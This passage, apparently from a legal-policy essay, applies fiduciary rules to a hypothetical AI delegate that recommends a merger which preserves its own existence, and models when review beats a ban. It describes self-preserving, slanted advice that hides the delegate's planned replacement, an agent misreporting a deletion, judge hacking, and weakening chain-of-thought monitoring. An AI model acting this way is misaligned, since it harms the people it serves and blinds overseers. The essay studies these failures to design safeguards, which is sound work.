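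The correlation determines how much a second opinion is worth. If two advisers make errors of the same typical size, and the correlation between their errors is r, the typical error of their average is

√((1 + r) ÷ 2)

times that of one adviser. With r at 0.2, averaging two opinions makes the typical error about 23% smaller. With r at 0.77, it makes it only about 6% smaller.

Adding more models may not help either. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a test question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%.

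Choosing a better model or a different brand does not ensure independence. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that more accurate models make more similar errors. A Google model and one from the company Writer, with no publicly known connection, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Models with a common origin may also favour each other's output. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) had AI judges score descriptions written by various models, and found signs that judges based on Qwen tended to prefer descriptions by other models in the same family.

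These studies measure mistakes about facts and forecasts, not bias caused by a stake in the outcome. A second AI could still help Alice, because it would have no instruction to promote the merger and would not be the system facing replacement. If it agreed with her delegate, she could worry somewhat less about self-interest, but she could be only slightly more confident that both had read the insurance terms correctly. To check the terms, she would do better to ask a human broker or get a binding quote from an insurer.

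## One merger proposal judged under each rule

In a hypothetical case with invented numbers, Alice's delegate proposes to merge with 999 other delegates into a single joint agent. If the merger is good, Alice saves $200 a year on insurance for five years, a total of $1,000. If it is bad, she loses $4,000, because the joint agent puts other members' claims ahead of hers and she eventually has to leave and start again without her records. The delegate benefits either way, because its memory and goals continue in the joint agent.

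### How good a reviewer has to be

A simple model shows when it is worth examining such a merger on its merits and when a ban serves Alice better. Count in hundreds of dollars, so that a good merger gains her G = 10 and a bad one costs her L = 40. Let q be the chance that a proposed merger is good, a the chance that a reviewer passes a bad one, and b the chance that the reviewer rejects a good one. A ban yields 0. Review yields, on average,

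q(1 − b)G − (1 − q)aL.

The first term is the gain from good mergers that pass, and the second is the loss from bad mergers that pass.

The reviewer stands for a court applying Langbein's best-interest rule, and the ban stands for the sole-interest rule. The ban simplifies the sole-interest rule, under which Alice could choose to keep a conflicted merger that suited her. But a supplier that would lose every merger she disliked has little reason to arrange one. The formula omits the delegate's own benefit because neither rule counts it in the merger's favour.

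The table assumes that the reviewer rejects one good merger in ten (b = 0.1).

| Chance that a proposal is good (q) | Chance that a bad one passes (a) | Gain from good mergers | Loss from bad mergers | Review compared with a ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 6.3 | 2.4 | 3.9 better |
| 0.7 | 0.525 | 6.3 | 6.3 | Equal |
| 0.7 | 0.6 | 6.3 | 7.2 | 0.9 worse |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 1.2 worse |

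When 70% of proposals are good, a reviewer can pass half of the bad ones and still do slightly better than a ban. The reviewer in the last row is as good as in the first, but the proposals are worse, possibly because of self-interest. Suppose 40 of every 100 possible mergers are good. A delegate with no stake might recognise and drop 43 of the 60 bad ones, so that 40 of the 57 it proposed would be good, or about 70%. A delegate that gains from every merger has a reason to propose all 100. The reviewer would then face 60 bad mergers instead of 17, and would have to pass fewer than 15% of them to do better than a ban.

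Langbein and Leslie were in effect arguing about different parts of this formula. Langbein stressed the 6.3 lost under a ban. Leslie worried about deterrence, which partly concerns q, because a fiduciary who is allowed to defend a conflicted deal in court has more reason to try one.

### The same facts under each rule

Under the sole-interest rule, the delegate's survival would be enough to let Alice undo the merger, unless her supplier could show valid consent or advance approval.

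Under the best-interest rule, the supplier could try to prove that the merger was prudent when the delegate recommended it. A 70% chance of success would not be enough without a further check, because the merger would lose $500 on average (0.7 × $1,000 − 0.3 × $4,000 = −$500). A bad merger loses four times what a good one gains, so a prudent delegate would need to be more than 80% sure. Review can provide that confidence, as in the first row of the table, where 91% of the mergers that pass are good. The figure is only 78% in the third row and 75% in the last, so a ban does better in both.

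If the delegate recommended the merger based on a general impression, the merger would therefore fail under both rules. The rules would give different results if the delegate had got binding quotes, checked the other households' debts and reached 90% confidence for good reasons, which would make the merger worth $500 to Alice on average. Alice could still undo the merger under the sole-interest rule, but a court following Langbein would probably uphold it, provided that no independent buying group had offered as much on safer terms.

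### What a court could learn from the delegate's records

Langbein trusted courts to judge conflicted deals because they now have better procedures, fuller records and more disclosure than Lord Eldon had. An AI delegate could leave excellent records of what happened, since software can log every message and payment. But Cheong and colleagues warn that without internal logs and the developer's instructions, it may be unclear whether a harmful output came from insufficient testing, a risk the company knew about, or a deliberate trade-off to prevent some greater harm.

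Logs are more reliable than the delegate's own account. Cheong and colleagues describe an AI agent that told a researcher it had deleted certain names from its memory. It had removed them from a stored file, but they were still in the text of the current session. A delegate could be similarly mistaken when it tells Alice that the joint agent no longer holds her records.

Logs of actions do not show why the delegate recommended the merger, but its chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write out before they answer, might. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) called reading this text a promising way to catch misbehaviour, but warned that it was imperfect and might be fragile. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that leading models had little ability to shape their written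 reasoning on request, which makes it harder for them to leave a misleading record.

A model's visible answer reveals much less than its hidden reasoning. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) describes tests in which open-weight models received misleading hints. In 55.4% of the cases where a model's hidden reasoning acknowledged the hint's influence, its visible answer did not. In 11.8% of the cases where a hint had influenced the model, neither text acknowledged it. If a delegate's stake works like those hints, a court that obtained the hidden reasoning would learn much more than Alice could from the delegate's messages, but would still miss the influence in some cases.

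A readable explanation may also differ from the real cause. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) separates three questions: whether anyone can see the reasoning, whether it reflects the model's internal computation, and whether a monitor can use it to detect a given behaviour. In one of the paper's two studies, a monitor correctly detected when a hint from an authority had changed a model's answer, yet seven analyses of the model's internals failed to isolate a compact mechanism behind the change. In the other, on security flaws in software, a monitor that had the correct answer did no better than always guessing the more common result.

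The first of those studies is less of a problem for Langbein's rule than it may seem, because his test is objective. A court would need to know whether the advice was sound, and perhaps whether the stake had changed it, but not how the change came about inside the model. An investigator could look for such a change by running copies of the delegate. If a copy recommended the merger in 90% of runs when it was facing replacement, and in 60% when its future was secure, the stake probably mattered, whatever reasons the delegate gave in writing. The investigator could put the same question to a copy a thousand times, which Chancery could not do with a witness. But the supplier would need to have kept the same version of the delegate, with its instructions and Alice's records, and the copy would have to behave in the test as the original did with her.

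The written record is probably getting less useful. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) finds that better base models and some design changes let models do more reasoning without writing it down, and that later training can make them better at controlling what they write. OpenAI calls its measures imperfect proxies but expects models to become harder to monitor as they become more intelligent. The UK's AI Security Institute, which tests leading models before release, reached a similar conclusion in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026). It found that many of the properties that make monitoring possible were weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected. The institute's summary, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), adds that overseers need to reconstruct incidents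 afterwards as well as stop harm in progress. A court hearing a dispute about a merger would depend on such a reconstruction.

O'Keefe and Winter (2026), in *Suspicious Minds*, argue that AI which nobody can monitor undermines accountability, and that people must not give up the ability to scrutinise AI in order to make it more capable. Langbein's premise about records therefore holds for what a delegate did, but it is becoming weaker for why the delegate did it.

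Disclosure has a similar limit, because the delegate may not know enough about its own reasons to disclose them. Langbein cites the official comment on the Uniform Trust Code, under which a trustee may have to give beneficiaries advance notice of dealings in assets that are "difficult to value or to replace". Alice's records and her power to dismiss her delegate fit that description, but the notice should come from the supplier or another person who can be held accountable for it, not from the delegate.

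### Can a weaker reviewer judge a stronger system?

The model's results depend heavily on *a*, the chance that a bad merger passes. A court, or the AI system that helps it read the logs, may be less capable than the delegate it is judging.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested this on coding and logic problems with known answers. A stronger model proposed a solution, and a weaker one judged whether it was right. In some versions, the stronger model also argued for its solution. In others, a separate critic, run on the same stronger model, could agree or disagree. The table gives the share of wrong solutions that the judge accepted, which corresponds to *a*. The percentages are approximate because they combine two sets of published figures.

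| Stronger model and its judge | Judge saw only the solution | Stronger model also defended it | A critic spoke too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, judged by Opus 4.5 | 41% | 70% | 47% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, judged by Qwen3.5-35B | 64% | 61% | 33% |
| gpt-oss-120B, judged by gpt-oss-20B | 40% | 42% | 42% |

In Alice's case, where 70% of proposals are good, review beats a ban only if a is below about 52%. The Claude and Qwen judges would have failed that test when given only one side's argument, and passed it when a critic's argument was added. The defence made the Claude judge accept far more wrong solutions, although it also stopped the judge from rejecting about a third of the right ones.

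The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at spotting errors and the judge checked the critic's claims. The gpt-oss judge mostly stopped checking once a critic was present. In one example, the critic pointed out that a program failed when its input was zero. The judge wrongly replied that the program had a special rule for zero, and accepted the program with 99% confidence.

A merger would be a harder test than these. The problems had right answers that a computer could confirm, and none of the models stood to gain from a wrong answer. A merger's quality may not be clear for years.

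A larger gap in ability makes oversight harder. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) tested whether weaker models could catch or resist stronger ones in four games, and used the results to estimate how often oversight would succeed across a gap of 400 Elo points. On this rating scale, which comes from chess, a player 400 points behind would usually win about one game in eleven. Even with intermediate models to bridge the gap in steps, the estimated success rate was 51.7% in debates before a judge and between 9.4% and 13.5% in the other three games (hidden flaws in code, a game of deception and a simulated escape). The study used the models of early 2025. The wide spread in its results suggests that the form of review matters as much as the reviewer's ability. In debates, more capable judges did better, but more capable debaters gained almost nothing.

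Training could also raise a over time. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) reports that when researchers trained models to win an AI judge's approval, the judge approved more of their answers, but the answers were no more accurate. It also describes earlier work in which the errors got past judges from other model families. If suppliers trained delegates on which merger proposals were approved, reviewers could approve more bad mergers every year without anyone intending it, and changing reviewers might not help.

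Some questions about the merger do not need a judge's opinion. *FormalJudge* (2026) found that AI judges got worse at spotting deception as the agents they judged grew larger, and that formal verification, in which a program tests precise conditions, outperformed the judges most on the largest agents. Such a program could confirm that the merger terms let Alice leave every year, or that no vote of the members could reduce her weight, but it could not establish that the merger was worth joining.

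### Undoing the merger

If a court ordered rescission after a year, the joint agent could return Alice's money, her passwords and a copy of her records. The supplier could restart her old delegate if it had saved the delegate's memory as well as the model, though the delegate would know nothing about the past year. But nobody could separate her information from a joint agent that had trained on everyone's records. Starting again from a version made before the merger would remove it, but the other 999 households would also lose a year of progress.

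The formula above assumes that a rejected merger does Alice no harm. That is true if the reviewer acts before the merger. Langbein's court would usually act afterwards. If u is the share of the loss that remains after a court has undone a bad merger, review yields

q(1 − b)G − (1 − q)[a + (1 − a)u]L.

If we use the favourable figures from the first row of the earlier table and assume that half of the loss is irreversible (u = 0.5), the term in square brackets is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. Review is then 0.9 worse than a ban, the same result as with a reviewer who passes 60% of bad mergers. Review beats a ban only if a court could undo at least about 60% of the harm. Irreversible harm is also a problem for the sole-interest rule if a supplier goes ahead with a merger anyway, because Alice's right to undo the merger would restore only part of her loss.

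Langbein concedes that beneficiaries cannot easily leave a trust, and that concession matters most here. Alice can dismiss her delegate before a merger, but after a single-successor merger she may be worse off than a trust beneficiary, because a trustee can at least hand the trust's property to a replacement.

### Recovering the gain

Disgorgement works well when the gain is money. If the supplier earned an extra $50 a year from each household, a court could order it to hand over $50,000 for the year. Alice's share would be only $50, so she would be unlikely to sue alone. The supplier would have little to fear unless the members could sue together or a regulator acted for them.

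A gain in capability is harder to take back. A court could order the supplier to withdraw the extra computing power or delete a model trained on the members' records. That would remove the joint agent's gain, but it would give Alice nothing and might leave her with a worse service. Continued operation is even harder to take back, for the same reason that it was hard to take back the jobs the Grumman officers had kept. Shutting down the joint agent would hurt the members who relied on it.

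A court could instead award money for what it cannot return. In the 1970s the executors of the painter Mark Rothko's estate sold his paintings in deals affected by conflicts of interest. Langbein notes that the New York courts awarded "appreciation damages", which reflected the paintings' later rise in value. A similar award could make the supplier pay what Alice's records had become worth to the joint agent, instead of the little they were worth when she handed them over. Someone would have to estimate that value, and one household's records may add almost nothing to those of a thousand others.

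The software could not pay any of this. Cheong and colleagues expect customers to struggle to show which company behind an agent caused the harm. They suggest strict liability for certain kinds of harm, and rules that shift the burden of proof to a defendant who controls the evidence. Langbein's presumption of disloyalty already shifts the burden in this way. If it applied to the supplier, Alice would not have to work out whether the model's developer, the host or the supplier had slanted the advice.

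The supplier might be insolvent by the time she sued, so the members could require insurance before they merged. In the most favourable version of the model, about 8.7% of the mergers that pass are bad. Insuring against a $4,000 loss would therefore cost about $350 per household before the insurer's expenses, which is over a third of the $1,000 that a good merger saves. The losses would also tend to arrive together, so if the joint agent is bad for most of its members, the insurer could owe up to $4 million at once.

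### Alice's click on "agree"

Suppose Alice approved the merger on her phone four minutes after her delegate recommended it. In its summary, the delegate mentioned the $200 saving and promised uninterrupted service but left out the planned replacement. She had let the delegate make her financial decisions for two years and had approved each of its last 200 suggestions within seconds.

On these facts, an English court would probably presume undue influence. If the other members knew enough to be put on inquiry, they would have to prove that she decided freely. They would probably fail, because she had no independent advice and nobody mentioned the delegate's stake.

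In a different version of the case, an adviser with no stake reads the original files, tells Alice about the replacement and explains that a coalition would get her most of the saving. She thinks about it for a week and still chooses the merger. Her consent would probably stand even if only 40% of such mergers turn out well, because the doctrine protects her freedom to decide, including her freedom to make a bad bet.

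Trust law also requires fair terms, so a supplier relying on Alice's consent under the sole-interest rule would still end up arguing about the merits. The difference from Langbein's rule is then that Alice was asked for her consent first.

Relying on Alice's consent makes her the reviewer in the model. Nothing in the experiments on persuasive AI suggests that she would reject 80% of bad mergers if her only information came from the delegate that stood to gain from them.

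### Four safeguards compared

Each main safeguard improves a different part of the formula. The table starts from a bad case, in which self-interest has reduced q to 0.4 and the reviewer passes 60% of bad mergers. Values are in hundreds of dollars, and a ban would score 0.

| Arrangement | What changes | Average value to Alice |
|---|---|---|
| Review after the merger | Half of the loss is irreversible | −15.6 |
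| Advance approval | A rejected merger does no harm | −10.8 |
| Advance approval and an adviser with no stake | a falls from 0.6 to 0.33 | −4.3 |
| Advance approval, with the delegate's gain removed | q rises from 0.4 to 0.7 | −0.9 |
| Advance approval and a trial period with exit | L falls from 40 to 8 | +0.7 |
| All four | All of these | +5.5 |

The ranking depends on the invented numbers, but the table shows why advance approval alone may not be enough. It does nothing about bad mergers that the reviewer approves. It is still worth having, because Langbein thought that a professional trustee might breach the duty of prudence by not asking a court first when the advantages of asking were overwhelming, and an irreversible merger looks like such a case. Cost is less of an obstacle than it is for a single family trust, because a thousand households splitting the bill for a $50,000 hearing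 would pay $50 each. Routine mergers might not need a hearing, just as executors under the Uniform Probate Code generally manage estates without court supervision. An heir who distrusts an executor can still ask the court to take over.

An adviser with no stake in the merger could lower *a*, as the critic did for the Qwen judge. The gpt-oss result shows that hiring one is not enough. The adviser also has to be good at finding faults, and should state them in a form that Alice or the reviewer can check, such as "clause 12 lets the operator change your weight without asking you". Elasky and colleagues found that a second model arguing for its own solution did not improve the judge's accuracy, so a supporting statement from Bob's delegate should count for little.

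The supplier could address the source of the problem by removing the delegate's gain. It could promise to keep the delegate running for another year, or to retire it and start the joint agent from a different model, whatever Alice decides. It could also give up any extra revenue. The supplier would have to make the promise before the delegate began looking at options, or the delegate's search might already be biased. Even then, nobody could be sure that q had fully recovered, because the delegate might expect to pursue its goals better with more computing power, or favour the merger for the sake of another agent it had worked with.

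Alice could join a coalition for a one-year trial while her old delegate stayed intact and the joint agent kept her records separate and did not train on them. The table assumes that if the merger was bad, she would notice and the trial would limit her loss to $800. If she noticed only half the time and otherwise stayed and lost the full $4,000, the trial's value in the table would fall from +0.7 to −5.0. The joint agent should not report on its own trial. Another agent could get quotes for her over the same year for comparison.

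### The best case for each rule

The best argument for the sole-interest rule is that nobody would know the value of a. A bad merger that passed would look like a good one, perhaps for years, so a legislature could not tell whether reviewers were passing 20% of bad mergers or 60%. It might be equally unsure whether q was 0.7 or 0.4. If all four combinations are equally likely, review after the fact would be worse than a ban by an average of $225 per proposal, even if a court could undo every merger it rejected. One reviewer's error would also affect a thousand households, and the same model might be proposing similar mergers to millions more. By comparison, Alice would lose at most $390 from a ban in any of the four combinations, and she could still merge if a person with no stake approved the merger first.

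Langbein's supporters could reply that a ban is worth 0 only if Alice loses nothing by declining the merger. Her alternative is a new system that someone also profits from selling her, so refusing to merge would not free her from advice given by someone with a stake in her choice. They could add that the law already lets people with conflicts of interest make irreversible decisions. Langbein's example is a wife who decides whether to end her unconscious husband's life support and who will inherit more if his care costs less. The Uniform Health-Care Decisions Act allows this, but the husband can name someone else in advance, relatives can go to court, and doctors can refuse an instruction that breaches accepted standards. The comparison is imperfect because somebody has to decide for the husband, while Alice can decline the merger.

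Their better argument is that Langbein's rule puts the burden of proof on the fiduciary, so unreadable reasoning should make courts reject more good mergers rather than pass more bad ones. Suppose a demanding court rejected half of the good mergers but passed only 10% of the bad. If the court acted before any harm was done, review would be worth 3.5 − 1.2 = 2.3 when 70% of proposals were good, and 2.0 − 2.4 = −0.4 when 40% were.

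The argument depends on judges counting doubt against the supplier, even when they hear a fluent case for the merger. The AI judges that Elasky and colleagues tested tended to do the opposite. In 14 of the 20 combinations of models and formats, at least 70% of the judge's mistakes were accepting a wrong answer.
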